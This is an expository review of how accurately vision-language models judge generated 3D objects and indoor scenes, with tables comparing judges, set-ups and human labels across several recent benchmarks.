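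The drop from 99% to 67% on surfaces suggests that the model learned to recognise the artificial damage better than the faults that unfamiliar generators produce. Maiti and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added a second image encoder designed to capture 3D structure. Accuracy on artificial text mismatches rose from 98% to 100%, but accuracy with new generators fell from 86% to 53%, so a developer who tested only on data resembling the training data would have chosen the version that was less accurate with new generators.

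*Hi3DEval* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) also used models to supply the training labels. Several commercial models scored whole objects, separate parts, and materials under different lighting, and a revision step then checked the scores for mistakes and corrected them. The combined scores were closer to people's than a single model's were. For one teapot, people gave 7.5, GPT-4.1 alone gave 5.0 and the group gave 7.3. The method costs about $0.15 per object, which is cheap enough to label thousands, but a judge trained on the labels will probably inherit any mistake the labelling models share.

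More reasoning does not seem to help much. Jia and colleagues ran GPT-5 with low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its correlation with people's geometry ratings was 0.256, 0.260 and 0.269 respectively. Asking for a written justification also made little difference. All the VLMs did better on prompt adherence than on geometry, which led Jia and colleagues to suspect the image-processing part of the model. They retrained that part of a small open model, left its language part unchanged, and got better results than any off-the-shelf VLM they had tried. This fits their explanation, although training on human ratings also teaches a model how strictly the raters use the scale.

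In that work, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the human rating for 44.5% of objects on geometry and 64.8% on adherence. Its geometry rating was within one point of the human rating for 89% of objects, but that is weak evidence of accuracy. The scale ran from 1 to 3, so a judge that always answered 2 would be within one point every time.

### Nine defects and 84 judging set-ups

An overall grade doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked about nine separate defects in objects made by two versions of Cube, the text-to-3D system of the game company Roblox. Five trained contract annotators labelled each of 1,006 objects, and the two 3D artists who wrote the checklist labelled 129. The table gives how common each defect was according to the annotators' majority vote, and how well each group agreed internally, corrected for chance:

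| Defect | Share of objects | Kappa among annotators | Kappa between artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 6.0% | 0.198 | 0.380 |
| Wrong pose or placement | 1.5% | 0.132 | 0.485 |
| Fused or incomplete parts | 27.1% | 0.281 | 0.424 |
| Extra geometry | 9.7% | 0.441 | 0.566 |
| Poor form or surface | 23.9% | 0.145 | 0.380 |
| Noisy, blurred or grainy texture | 81.9% | 0.054 | 0.359 |
| Misplaced or overlapping texture | 55.2% | 0.168 | 0.284 |
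| Lighting or shadow painted into the texture | 73.1% | 0.155 | 0.277 |
| Texture that doesn't match the prompt | 22.0% | 0.256 | 0.316 |

People could rotate the object and zoom in, while a VLM received a single image containing a grid of views. Zhao and colleagues varied the grid and the instructions systematically. There were three camera arrangements (one with six views and two with fourteen), seven kinds of visual input (colour, depth, normals or bare geometry, alone or combined with colour) and four versions of the instructions, from one sentence per defect to a full checklist with examples. This makes 3 × 7 × 4 = 84 set-ups, and eight VLMs judged the objects with each. The gaps between the best and worst option, in Matthews correlation (MCC) with the annotators' majority vote, were:

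| What varied | Geometry | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.169 | 0.117 |
| Visual input | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Camera arrangement | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Instructions | 0.009 | 0.023 |

The choice of model mattered far more than anything else a developer could change. Averaged over all set-ups, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.207 on geometry and Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.038. The texture column covers only the 48 set-ups that included colour.

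Fourteen views did no better than six, and adding depth or normal images to the colour views did not consistently improve results. The best set-up on average used six colour views and the full checklist, and it was also one of the cheapest to run. Its lead was small. When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly resampled the objects, it came first for geometry in only 45% of the samples. The best choice also depended on the VLM, since a change that helped one could hurt another. These results cover only views packed into one image. Zhao and colleagues did not test separate images, video or a judge that can rotate the object, all of which they consider plausibly stronger.

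Set-ups without colour did clearly worse, even on geometry. Zhao and colleagues caution that colour may help partly because it gives the judge the same evidence as the people who produced the reference labels, who saw the objects in colour. Testing this would require people to label the objects without colour.

A further experiment ran the same 84 set-ups with four VLMs on 358 objects from another generator, TRELLIS, to test whether the findings depended on Cube. For geometry, the six-view colour set-up came first again, and the rankings of set-ups on Cube and TRELLIS had a correlation of 0.43. For texture, the correlation was 0.27, and the six-view colour set-up fell to twentieth place. A developer can probably reuse the geometry settings on a new generator, but should test the texture settings again.

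### Comparing judges with people

Besides comparing the VLMs with one artist, Zhao and colleagues scored them against three other sets of labels, all with the six-view colour set-up. In two of the four cases they also scored a person against the same labels:

| Labels treated as correct | Objects | Person, geometry | Best VLM, geometry | Person, texture | Best VLM, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
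| One artist's | 129 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.312 | 0.206 |
| Majority of four annotators | 506 | 0.316 | 0.259 | 0.289 | 0.219 |
| Only cases where both artists agree | 129 | – | 0.298 | – | 0.406 |
| Majority of five annotators | 1,006 | – | 0.301 | – | 0.169 |

The person is the other artist in the first row and a fifth annotator in the second. Both outscored every VLM on both kinds of defect. Scores from different rows can't be compared. For example, the 0.406 for texture excludes every case on which the artists disagreed, so it doesn't show that a VLM beat the artist's 0.312.

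The last row comes from a check of GPT-6 Astra, which appeared after the main study. It scored 0.301 on geometry, compared with 0.220 for the next-best model, but on texture it was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.169 and 0.168). Its geometry score is close to the annotator's 0.316 in the second row. The second row's test also seems to give higher scores, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 0.259 against four annotators but 0.204 against all five on the same 506 objects. GPT-6 Astra may therefore already match a trained annotator on geometry, but Zhao and colleagues did not run that comparison or test the model against the artists' labels.

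All these numbers are low partly because the labels are noisy. Suppose that each object either has a defect or doesn't, and that two artists make independent mistakes. The correlation between their labels is then the product of each artist's correlation with the truth:

r(artist 1, artist 2) = r(artist 1, truth) × r(artist 2, truth)

If the two artists are equally good, each one's correlation with the truth is the square root of their correlation with each other, or about √0.519 = 0.72 for geometry and √0.312 = 0.56 for texture. A perfect judge compared with one artist would get these scores rather than 1. Dividing the best VLMs' scores by these values estimates their correlation with the truth as 0.403 / 0.72 = 0.56 on geometry and 0.206 / 0.56 = 0.37 on texture.

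These estimates are rough because each MCC is an average over several defects. The artists also wrote the checklist together and probably share some mistakes, which would put their correlations with the truth below 0.72 and 0.56. Still, the calculation suggests that noisy labels explain much of the gap between 0.403 and 1, but not why the VLMs score lower than the artist.

Weak agreement also makes it harder to choose a judge. Ranking the 12 VLMs by the artists' labels and by the annotators' labels gave similar orders for geometry (rank correlation 0.84) but less similar orders for texture (0.67). When a judge disagrees with a label, the benchmark can't show whether the judge misread the images, the images didn't show the defect, or the label was wrong.

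Zhao and colleagues also ranked the VLMs among 42 individual annotators, this time treating the artists' labels as the truth in cases where both artists agreed. The strongest VLMs did better than about 70% of the annotators on geometry and about 75% on texture. But when the other annotators' votes were treated as the truth, a held-out annotator beat every VLM. Annotators probably share habits, such as overlooking texture flaws that an artist would report, which help them predict one another's labels but not an artist's. A studio that wants to enforce its artists' standards may therefore do better with a strong VLM than with a typical contract annotator, though a second artist would still be better.

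### False alarms and missed defects

The 12 VLMs in the main comparison reported some defects too often and others too rarely. The table shows averages over all 12, first against the cases where the artists agreed and then against the annotators' majority:

| Defect | Reports that were correct (artists) | Real defects reported (artists) | Reports that were correct (annotators) | Real defects reported (annotators) |
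|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 32% | 42% | 14% | 35% |
| Misplaced or overlapping texture | 86% | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Noisy, blurred or grainy texture | 71% | 56% | 89% | 31% |
| Poor form or surface | 67% | 53% | 31% | 50% |
| Lighting painted into the texture | 47% | 66% | 69% | 60% |

The models often reported missing parts in complete objects, judged by either set of labels. Among 1,000 objects of which 60 lack a part, a judge with the models' average performance on the annotators' labels would flag about 150, only 21 of them correctly. As a filter, it would discard about 129 complete objects and keep 39 incomplete ones. The instructions may encourage false alarms, because they count a part as missing if people would commonly expect the object to have it, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

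By contrast, the judges were usually right when they reported misplaced texture, but they missed at least three quarters of the real cases. Instructing the judges to be stricter in general would therefore be a poor remedy, because it would probably produce more false alarms about missing parts.

Whether the VLMs report poor surfaces and painted-in lighting too often or too rarely depends on whose labels are used. They reported poor surfaces less often than the artists did, but more often than the annotators did. A developer has to decide whose threshold is right before correcting this kind of bias.

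Annotators could mark eight of the nine defects as severe, and the VLMs caught severe cases somewhat more often, reporting 43% of them compared with 36% of all cases. Zhao and colleagues write that judges caught roughly nine-tenths of severe defects, but their own averages don't support that figure. Yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish severe defects from minor ones, so a developer who wants to reject only badly broken objects would need to ask about severity directly.

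### Why ranking generators is easier

Measures that are weak on single objects can still rank generators well. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), Gao, Shu and colleagues had 12 VLMs write programs that build objects in the 3D software Blender. People cast about 3,100 votes between pairs of results, which gave each model an Elo rating. The image encoder SigLIP-2, a newer relative of CLIP, measured how closely views of each object resembled views of a reference object. Each model's average similarity had a correlation of 0.964 with its Elo rating.

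The averages behind this figure were very close. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged a similarity of 0.824 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.814, while their Elo ratings were 1,147 and 1,006, so people would be expected to prefer Gemini's object about 69% of the time. A difference of 0.010 would mean little on one object, but Gao and colleagues could use it because they averaged over 212 kinds of object, each attempted from text and from images. They excluded programs that failed to run.

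Similarity was almost useless for detecting single defects. Zhao and colleagues gave CLIP contrasting descriptions of objects with and without each defect, and set the thresholds using labelled examples. Its MCC was 0.029 for geometry and 0.047 for texture against the artists' agreed labels, and about zero against the annotators'. Besides averaging, the two tests differ in their comparisons and encoders. Gao and colleagues compared images with images of a known target, while Zhao and colleagues compared images with text and used an older encoder. But *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* also reports that measures requiring little compute perform worse than VLM judges.

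A made-up example shows what averaging does. Generator A makes good objects 80% of the time and generator B 50% of the time. A poor judge passes 80% of good objects and 50% of faulty ones. It will then pass 74% of A's objects and 65% of B's. In general,

difference in pass rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in real quality

which here is 0.3 × 30 points = 9 points. With 1,000 objects from each generator, chance would typically move this difference by only about 2 points, so the judge will almost certainly rank A first. Yet 38% of the objects it passes from B are faulty.

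The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both generators. If B's faults are harder to see, and the judge passes 70% of B's faulty objects instead of 50%, B's pass rate rises to 75% and B ranks above A. Judging more objects won't correct this, because the error is the same every time.

Models often agree with people much more on overall quality than on single defects. *Decompose, Verify, Evolve* (2026) compares several methods of reconstructing the same object. On 65 objects, two VLM judges agreed with people about which of two reconstructions was better 86% to 87% of the time, excluding ties, and ranked the methods in the same overall order. A single participant matched the average of the other four 94.9% of the time. In such comparisons, a judge can consider everything it sees, and the better reconstruction may be better in several ways at once.

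The choice of test items can also raise agreement. *P3D-Bench* (2026) reports correlations of 0.961 and 0.951 between a judge's grades and people's on two tasks. But each correlation is based on ten objects, and each grade averages three criteria. The researchers chose the objects to span low to high scores, and very good objects are easy to tell from very bad ones. When people in the same study answered specific questions about objects made from text, they agreed with the judge only 68.3% of the time.

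Ranking becomes difficult again when the generators are similar. Zhao and colleagues took 462 prompts for which both versions of Cube had produced an object, and asked which version had more of each defect. By the human labels, the versions differed significantly on six of the nine defects. For each judge, they counted how many of these six differences it found in the same direction, and how many were also statistically significant:

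| Judge | Same direction as people | Same direction and significant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 6 | – |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0 of 6 | – |

Six differences are too few to rank the judges closely. If the six were independent, a judge that guessed would get at least five directions right about 11% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best geometry score on the cases where the artists agreed, got four right, while the much weaker GPT-5 Mini got five. The weakest judges are still a poor choice for this job, since a team relying on Mistral Small 3.1 would have picked the wrong version on all six defects.

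## How accurately models judge whole scenes

A scene can fail even when every object in it is well made. The example kitchen might have three chairs instead of four, the kettle might float above the stove, or a chair leg might pass through the table. A judge can look for such faults in pictures, or a program can read the scene's stored data, and which works better depends on the fault:

| What to check | Better evidence | Reason |
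|---|---|---|
| Count: four chairs | Stored data, once a model has identified the objects | Objects hide one another in pictures, but a file may list a chair under a meaningless name |
| Relation: chairs around the table | Stored data for distances and directions, a model for the wording | Pictures flatten depth, but "around" has no exact definition |
| Support: kettle standing on the stove | Stored data | A gap of a few centimetres is hard to see |
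| Collision: chair leg inside the table | Stored data | The overlap lies inside a solid object |
| Coherence: a believable, usable kitchen | Pictures for style, stored data for whether a person could walk through | No list of positions shows whether the room looks right |

### Judging from pictures alone

In *Apples on the Table?*, Kang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested how well VLMs can judge scenes from pictures alone. They wrote 130 descriptions of indoor scenes, with 1,250 requirements in total. For each description, they built one scene that matched it and one that violated it, making 260 scenes. The VLMs saw each scene from four viewpoints and answered three times. A scene passed only if it met every requirement.

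| Method | Kappa, whole description | Kappa, single requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1, pictures only | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures only | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1, pictures only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, with tools | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1, with tools | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When judging scenes against whole descriptions, the judges that saw only pictures were right about 52% of the time, and GPT-4.1 with tools was right about 82% of the time. Accuracy here equals (1 + kappa) / 2 because half of the scenes matched their descriptions, which makes chance agreement 50% however often a judge passes a scene.

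The precision and recall figures suggest that the picture-only judges gave nearly every scene the same verdict. That verdict was probably "fail", because a description has about ten requirements and a single mistaken "no" fails the scene. Part of the poor result therefore comes from this strict rule. But the figures for single requirements, which the rule doesn't affect, were also low.

In one example, a description asked for a flashlight and a laptop facing the same direction, but the scene contained neither. A picture-only judge reported finding both and failed the scene because they faced different directions. The judge was right to fail the scene but gave the wrong reason, so anyone using its criticism to repair the scene would have tried to rotate the missing objects instead of adding them.

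In the last two rows, the model can query the scene with 21 tools that list rooms and objects, look up positions and materials, or take new pictures. To check "the cup is on the red table", the model first finds the table and its colour, then checks where the cup is. With tools, the small Qwen3-VL 8B did better than GPT-5.1 did with pictures. On single objects, Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of views, but they never gave a judge access to stored data.

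Kang and colleagues also switched off groups of tools. Removing the tools that read the scene's text data lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on whole descriptions by about 5%. Removing the tools that query the simulator and those that describe images lowered it by about 25%. The simulator tools supply both spatial relations and new pictures, so the larger drop doesn't show how much of the gain came from data and how much from better views.

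*SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) compared a picture-based judge with a program that uses no pictures. The program checks a room's floor plan against statistics from three collections of indoor scenes and images, such as how large a desk usually is, what stands near it and which way it faces. Sixteen people compared rooms on whether the objects made sense together, faced the right way and avoided overlapping. The program agreed with people in 94.4% of comparisons for easy rooms and 83.3% for complex ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given rendered views, agreed in 58.8% for easy rooms and 47.1% for complex ones, about what guessing would give.

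These percentages match 17 of 18, 15 of 18, 10 of 17 and 8 of 17, so each probably comes from fewer than 20 comparisons. The exact values are therefore imprecise, but the gap between the two methods is hard to explain by chance. Gemini disagreed with people most about overlap, while the program always agreed with them on that criterion.

The program has its own bias, because it measures how typical a room is. It would probably penalize a bookcase placed deliberately to divide a room. It also can't detect whether a kettle is blue.

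On this evidence, models judging from pictures are least reliable about overlap and exact placement, and when they give a single verdict on a long description. Their counts are also doubtful. Hu, Bell and Zheng found that a VLM miscounts objects even in a single image, and in a scene it also has to work out whether a chair in one view is the same chair as in another. But these tests used models from 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 caught most of the intersections in *Non-penetrating World Models*, so newer models may detect overlap much better, at least when movement reveals it.

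### The effect of viewpoint

A score based on an image also depends on the camera's position. Sengupta and colleagues show a piano room that Gemini scored at 75% from one view and 55% from another. They report the variance between pairs of scores, so the differences below are calculated as twice the square root of that variance. Scoring the same top view again changed one generator's score for sensible arrangement by about 8.8 points. Moving the camera from the top to the left side changed another generator's orientation score by about 18.8 points.

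Those shifts are large compared with the differences the judge was supposed to measure. Gemini's average scores for six generator set-ups ranged from 55.3 to 59.9. Each average covers three criteria, so a shift of 18.8 points in one criterion moves the average by 6.3 points, which is more than the 4.6-point range across all six set-ups. The order of the generators reversed depending on the view.

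Views from inside the room may work better than views from above. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Video Perception Models for 3D Scene Synthesis*, had three generators each build 100 rooms, and 30 graduate students rated the results. The researchers then measured how well several automatic scores matched those ratings:

| Measure | View | Kendall's tau with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | One from above | 0.06 |
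| BLIPScore (a similar measure from another image-text model) | One from above | 0.07 |
| VQAScore | One from above | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o ranking | One from above | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o ranking | Several from inside the room | 0.39 |

For the last row, a virtual camera at the centre of the room turned through a full circle and took a picture every 30 degrees. GPT-4o received the pictures for all three generators together and ranked them. Huang and colleagues suggest that views from above hide the details that identify objects and are rare in these models' training data.

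The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint, because the judge had about a dozen pictures from inside the room and only one from above. The students had also watched a video from the centre of the room, so some of the extra agreement may come from seeing the same evidence. A camera at the centre also has blind spots, such as the space behind a tall cabinet. A tau of 0.39 still leaves a lot of disagreement over individual rooms.

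Averaging helps here, as it does with single objects. BLIPScore, VQAScore and the GPT-4o ranking described above agreed only weakly with people on individual rooms, but each put the three generators in the same order as people's overall preferences did. CLIPScore swapped two of them. With only three generators, a random order would be right one time in six.

Rendered images can help a model criticize a layout even when scores based on such images are unreliable. Sengupta and colleagues had models revise their own room layouts using different kinds of feedback, and scored the results with the floor-plan program. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an orientation score of 43.7 with rule-based feedback, 50.7 with feedback from a language model that read the layout as text, and 55.8 with feedback from a VLM that saw rendered images. The rules covered only room boundaries, missing objects and overlaps, not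 orientation, so the gain from text to images is more informative. That gain was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, from 48.6 to 49.1.

### Rules that need a model's help

A program can measure the distance between a chair and a table only if it knows which objects are the chair and the table. Tam, Pun and colleagues (2025), in *SceneEval*, therefore used a VLM for identification and interpretation, and geometry for most of the measuring. They prepared 500 room descriptions, each with a list of requirements, for instance that exactly one mirror faces an exercise bike. GPT-4o first looks at a front view of every object in a generated scene and matches it to a category on the list. Nine metrics follow:

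| Metric | What the program measures | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | Number of matched objects | Matches objects to categories |
| Attributes | – | Judges colour, material, size and so on from two pictures, one with a human figure for scale |
| Relations between objects | Positions, distances and directions | Translates the wording into one or more of 13 fixed relations |
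| Relations to walls, doors and rooms | Positions, distances and directions | Translates the wording into one of 10 fixed relations |
| Collision | Overlap between the shapes of any two objects | – |
| Support | Contact within 1 cm, and for standing objects whether the centre lies above the contact area | Decides whether the object belongs on the floor, a wall, the ceiling or another object |
| Navigability | Largest connected part of the free floor | – |
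| Accessibility | Free space at the sides from which people use the object | Picks those sides from a text description |
| Out of bounds | Whether the object lies above the room's floor | – |

Tam and colleagues compared the first four metrics with their own check of 500 scenes, and with the answers of ten people who inspected 125 scenes in a 3D viewer. The supplement to *SceneEval* repeats the first comparison with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

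| Metric | Researchers' check | User study | Kappa with the weaker model (researchers' check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 89.8% (kappa 0.75) | 89.5% (0.72) | 0.50 |
| Attributes | 83.5% (0.56) | 89.9% (0.57) | 0.26 |
| Relations between objects | 94.6% (0.72) | 91.7% (0.58) | 0.43 |
| Relations to the room | 94.1% (0.77) | 88.1% (0.56) | 0.47 |

The kappas are more informative than the percentages, because none of the six generators satisfied more than 11.5% of the relations between objects.

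With the weaker model, agreement with the user study fell the most for attributes, which depend entirely on the VLM, to a kappa of 0.12. The geometric metrics also got worse, because if the model mistakes a desk for the dining table, the program measures every distance from the wrong object. Tam and colleagues report no comparison with people for the five metrics of physical plausibility.

Geometric rules also require someone to decide what ordinary words mean. "Next to" means a gap of up to half a metre, but the score falls off gradually beyond that, so by the published formula a gap of nearly 0.8 metres still passes. For N objects around a central one, the formula is:

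score = (1 / 2N) × Σ [(1 − dᵢ)² + (1 − aᵢ)²]

Here dᵢ is the gap between object i's distance from the centre and the average distance, divided by that average, and aᵢ is how far the object's angle departs from even spacing. A score above 0.5 passes. Suppose the kitchen's four chairs are spaced 90 degrees apart around the table, with two of them 0.8 metres from its middle and the other two against the walls, 2.4 metres away. The average distance is 1.6 metres, so every dᵢ is 0.5 and every aᵢ is 0. The score is 0.625, so the kitchen passes, although most people would say that only two of the chairs are at the table.

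When Kang and colleagues tried this method on their own scenes, it couldn't assess 41% of the requirements. On the rest, its kappa was only 0.12 per requirement, far below the 0.56 to 0.77 that Tam and colleagues had found. Kang and colleagues blame misidentified objects and rigid definitions of words such as "beside". In the scene without a laptop, for example, the method misidentified a black painting on the wall as a laptop. The scenes also differed, since those in the original test often failed their descriptions badly, while half of those in the later test met every requirement. The later test may also have favoured the rival method that Kang and colleagues were presenting, which was built on the same simulator as the test scenes. Still, the drop shows that a developer can't assume a checker validated on one collection of scenes will work on another.

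Measuring only one kind of physical fault can also be misleading. Of the six generators, LayoutGPT had the lowest share of colliding objects (11.5%) and almost perfect navigability, but it had placed 72% of its objects at least partly outside the room, where they didn't collide with anything or block the floor.

### Combining a game engine with a judge

The evaluator that Ye and colleagues built for Code4Scene (September 2026) combines stored data, targeted pictures and overall impressions. After a coding agent has saved a scene in the Unreal game engine, the evaluator works through these steps:

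1. It reopens the scene in a fresh copy of the engine and checks that the scene loads, contains enough objects and isn't missing any files. A scene that fails gets zero.
2. It takes the list of requirements, which software extracted from the prompt in advance, and settles what it can from stored data, such as whether an object is present and how many there are.
3. For the remaining requirements, it locates the relevant objects and takes pictures that show them clearly.
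4. A VLM, Qwen 3.8 27B, looks at those pictures and answers "match", "mismatch" or "unknown". If the answer is unknown, the evaluator can try another view and then force a choice. A requirement that stays unresolved scores zero.
5. The same VLM grades the whole scene from four overview pictures.
6. A program measures support and collisions.

For scenes built from text, the final score is

score = 0.2D + 0.6O + 0.2P

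where D is the detailed score from the requirements, O is the overview score and P is the physical score. Each runs from 0 to 1.

The overview score combines four grades: match with the prompt (40%), layout (25%), style and atmosphere (20%), and completeness (15%). A separate VLM call that omits the prompt checks for torn, stretched or collapsed shapes and can lower the score by up to a quarter. If it confidently finds a severe defect in at least two views, the score can't exceed 0.40.

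With these weights, the final score depends mostly on a model's general assessment of four pictures. Spatial requirements, the weakest category for all 14 agents tested, make up a fifth of the detailed score, or 4% of the total. Layout also counts for up to 15% of the total through the overview score.

Half of the physical score is the share of objects with something beneath them. An object passes if its underside is no more than 5 cm above the ground or an object below it. The program doesn't check whether the lower object is itself supported, so a kettle on a floating stove passes. The other half is the share of objects free of collisions. The program first looks for overlapping boxes, then uses the engine's collision shapes to measure the depth of the overlap. It ignores any overlap shallower than a threshold, which is 5% of the object's shortest side but at least 5 cm and at most 50 cm.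 These tolerances avoid failing a scene over trivial contact, but they also let a cup sink 4 cm into a table.

Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first overall on the public test cases, ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 0.796 to 0.785, because it scored 0.980 on the physical checks and Astra scored 0.738. Astra scored higher on the two parts that a VLM judges from pictures, with 0.797 combined to Fable's 0.749.

### Testing the combined evaluator

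To compare the evaluator with people, Ye and colleagues collected scenes that seven agents had built from 16 prompts. Student annotators ranked the scenes three at a time, and the researchers combined the rankings into a consensus order for each prompt. On four prompts set aside for testing, the evaluator agreed with the consensus on 86.9% of 84 pairs. It agreed with individual annotators 79.4% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (81.0%).

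The test was less independent than it sounds. Ye and colleagues had arrived at the weights after earlier work that used the human judgements on all 16 prompts, including the four they later set aside. They describe the result as a retrospective holdout, and say that it doesn't test the evaluator on unseen prompts. They also had a program search for better weights using only the other 12 prompts, and measured agreement with individual preferences:

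| Weights | 12 prompts used for the search | 4 prompts set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Fitted to individual preferences | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Fitted to the consensus | 80.8% | 74.6% |

The fitted weights did better on the prompts used to find them and worse on the others, a typical sign of overfitting. The adopted weights had an unfair advantage in the last column because the earlier work had also used those four prompts.

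Both searches gave no weight to support, and one based the prompt-related part of the overview score entirely on style and atmosphere. These weights may reflect the test more than what makes a good scene. The annotators saw only the four overview pictures that the VLM uses for the overview score, and small gaps and hidden collisions are hard to see in them. The study therefore can't show whether the physical checks are accurate or whether they deserve the 20% of the score that the researchers fixed in advance.

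The seven agents also didn't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5, three of the four best overall. Agreement might be lower among scenes from the strongest agents, since judges tend to do worse when systems are closely matched. No one reviewed the automatically extracted requirements by hand, so a mistake in a prompt's list would affect every agent's score on that prompt.

Ye and colleagues tested repeatability by scoring 54 scenes, made by nine agents from six hand-picked prompts, three times each. Between any two runs, the rankings of the nine agents had a Kendall's tau of 0.889 to 0.944, meaning one or two of the 36 pairs of agents changed order. An agent's average score typically varied by about 1.3 points out of 100 at most, much less than the shifts Sengupta and colleagues saw when they asked Gemini for the same grade twice. Asking many small questions and setting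 the model to give its most likely answer probably both helped.

But the test reused the pictures, so it didn't repeat the choice of camera positions, the step that caused the largest shifts for Gemini. It repeated only the questions about individual requirements, which make up 20% of the final score, and not the overview grading, which makes up 60%.

A separate experiment tested whether the scenes were usable. A simulated walker the size of a person tried to follow routes through them, and the researchers multiplied the share of objects it could reach by the share of routes it completed. Across eight agents, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the construction scores. The sample is small, and some scenes came from prompts that the researchers later dropped, but the test doesn't depend on a model's opinion or on what people noticed in pictures.

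When the correct scene already exists, the evaluator can calculate the whole score without a judge. In the editing half of the benchmark, an agent must repair a damaged scene using pictures of the original. A program compares the result with the original, object by object, and accepts a repair only if the object's position is within 5 cm of the original, its rotation within 5 degrees and its size within 5%. The agents repaired all the damage in 187 attempts, but in 64 of these they also added, changed or deleted something else, which a judge asked only about the repairs would have had no reason to penalize.

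## Errors that judges make repeatedly

Asking a judge the same question again exposes some of its mistakes but not others. If it counts four chairs in a kitchen, then five, then four, the error is random, and combining several answers reduces it. If it counts five every time because it takes a stool for a chair, the error is systematic, and asking again only repeats it. For an item x, one run of the judge gives

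score = true quality + b(x) + e

where b(x) is the systematic error on that item and e is a random error that averages out to zero. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance of e by n but leaves b(x) as it was.

Random errors hardly affect averages. In *MultiBanana* (2025), GPT and Gemini graded composed images from 1 to 10, and the total scores of two generators had standard errors below 0.1 across three runs. Single ratings vary more. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which covers only judges of text, had each judge rate the same answer ten times, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most common one.

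A developer can remove this variation by making the model always give its most likely answer. The judge then gives the same verdict each time it sees the same input, but its verdicts become no more accurate. Two judges of 3D objects that ran this way, described below, still reversed about 26% of their verdicts when the two objects swapped places.

Judges' counting errors often go mostly in one direction. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' counts with people's on generated images of seven things, such as chairs, drawers and clover leaflets. It divided the average signed error by the average size of the errors, which gives 0 if overcounts and undercounts cancel and 1 if every error is in the same direction. Qwen3.5-27B made few errors, but its ratio was about 0.7, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's was 0.86. Both mostly overcounted. GPT-5.5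 matched people's count on only 60% of the clover images and overcounted by half a leaflet on average. Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 57%. Newer models may do better.

### The order of presentation

A VLM reads its inputs in sequence, so its answer can depend on an item's position as well as its content. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts. It picked the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if position made no difference, and reordering the images changed its choice on 54.0% of prompts. When arbitrary codes replaced the labels A to D, the share of first picks rose to 51.8%, so the model was favoring the first position rather than the letter A.

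The effect of presentation order varies with the model and the material. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the better image 55.3% of the time when it was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right. *AesRM* (2026) reports that the comparison model UniRM changed its choice when the order was swapped on 29.9% of the video pairs in one collection but 10.4% in another. The pairs in the first collection may have been harder to tell apart.

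Over many comparisons, randomly shuffling the order stops the bias from favouring one generator, but each verdict still depends partly on chance. A stricter correction is to ask the judge in every order and keep only the choices that stay the same. In *When the Judge Acts*, this left 54.0% of the prompts without a usable verdict, but on the other 46.0% the judge's advantage over a random pick was more than twice as large as on all prompts.

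Training can also make a judge less sensitive to the order of the outputs. *MJ1* (2026) rewards a judge for giving the same answer after a swap. *VisionQ* (2026) moved each output to a new position and checked whether the judge's choice moved with it. The choice did so on 37% of questions before training and 58% afterwards, so even the trained judge often failed.

Swapping the positions of two objects doesn't reveal errors that depend on the objects themselves. A judge that always picks the brighter object will pick it in either position and pass the test every time, while a judge that picks at random will pass half the time.

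### Two judges for 3D objects

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, built a procedure around this correction. A mesh is the surface of a 3D object, made of small flat faces. Two generators, Stable Fast 3D and TripoSR, each built a mesh from a single photograph of each of 60 household objects. The researchers also made a damaged copy of every mesh by removing faces, which gave four candidates per object and six possible pairs. The procedure then runs as follows:

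1. A program scales each mesh to the same size and renders it from 24 fixed viewpoints around it.
2. A VLM sees the renders of two meshes made from the same photograph and picks the better one.
3. It judges the pair again in the opposite order. If the two verdicts conflict, the researchers discard them.
4. A VLM from another family, working separately, provides a check on the first.

The judges were two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. About 26% of their verdicts depended on the order in which the pair was presented, and discarding those left 262 pairs. The discarded share was around 40% in earlier, smaller samples, so it isn't a stable property of the judge. Discarding these verdicts made the judges look much more reliable. In one example, agreement between them rose from 33% to 71%.

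The two models agreed on 83% of the 120 pairs for which each gave a consistent verdict, for a kappa of 0.66. Asaria and colleagues then tested whether measures that take less compute could replace the judge. They tried a geometry score, based on properties such as whether the surface is closed or intersects itself, and the CLIP similarity of the rendered views.

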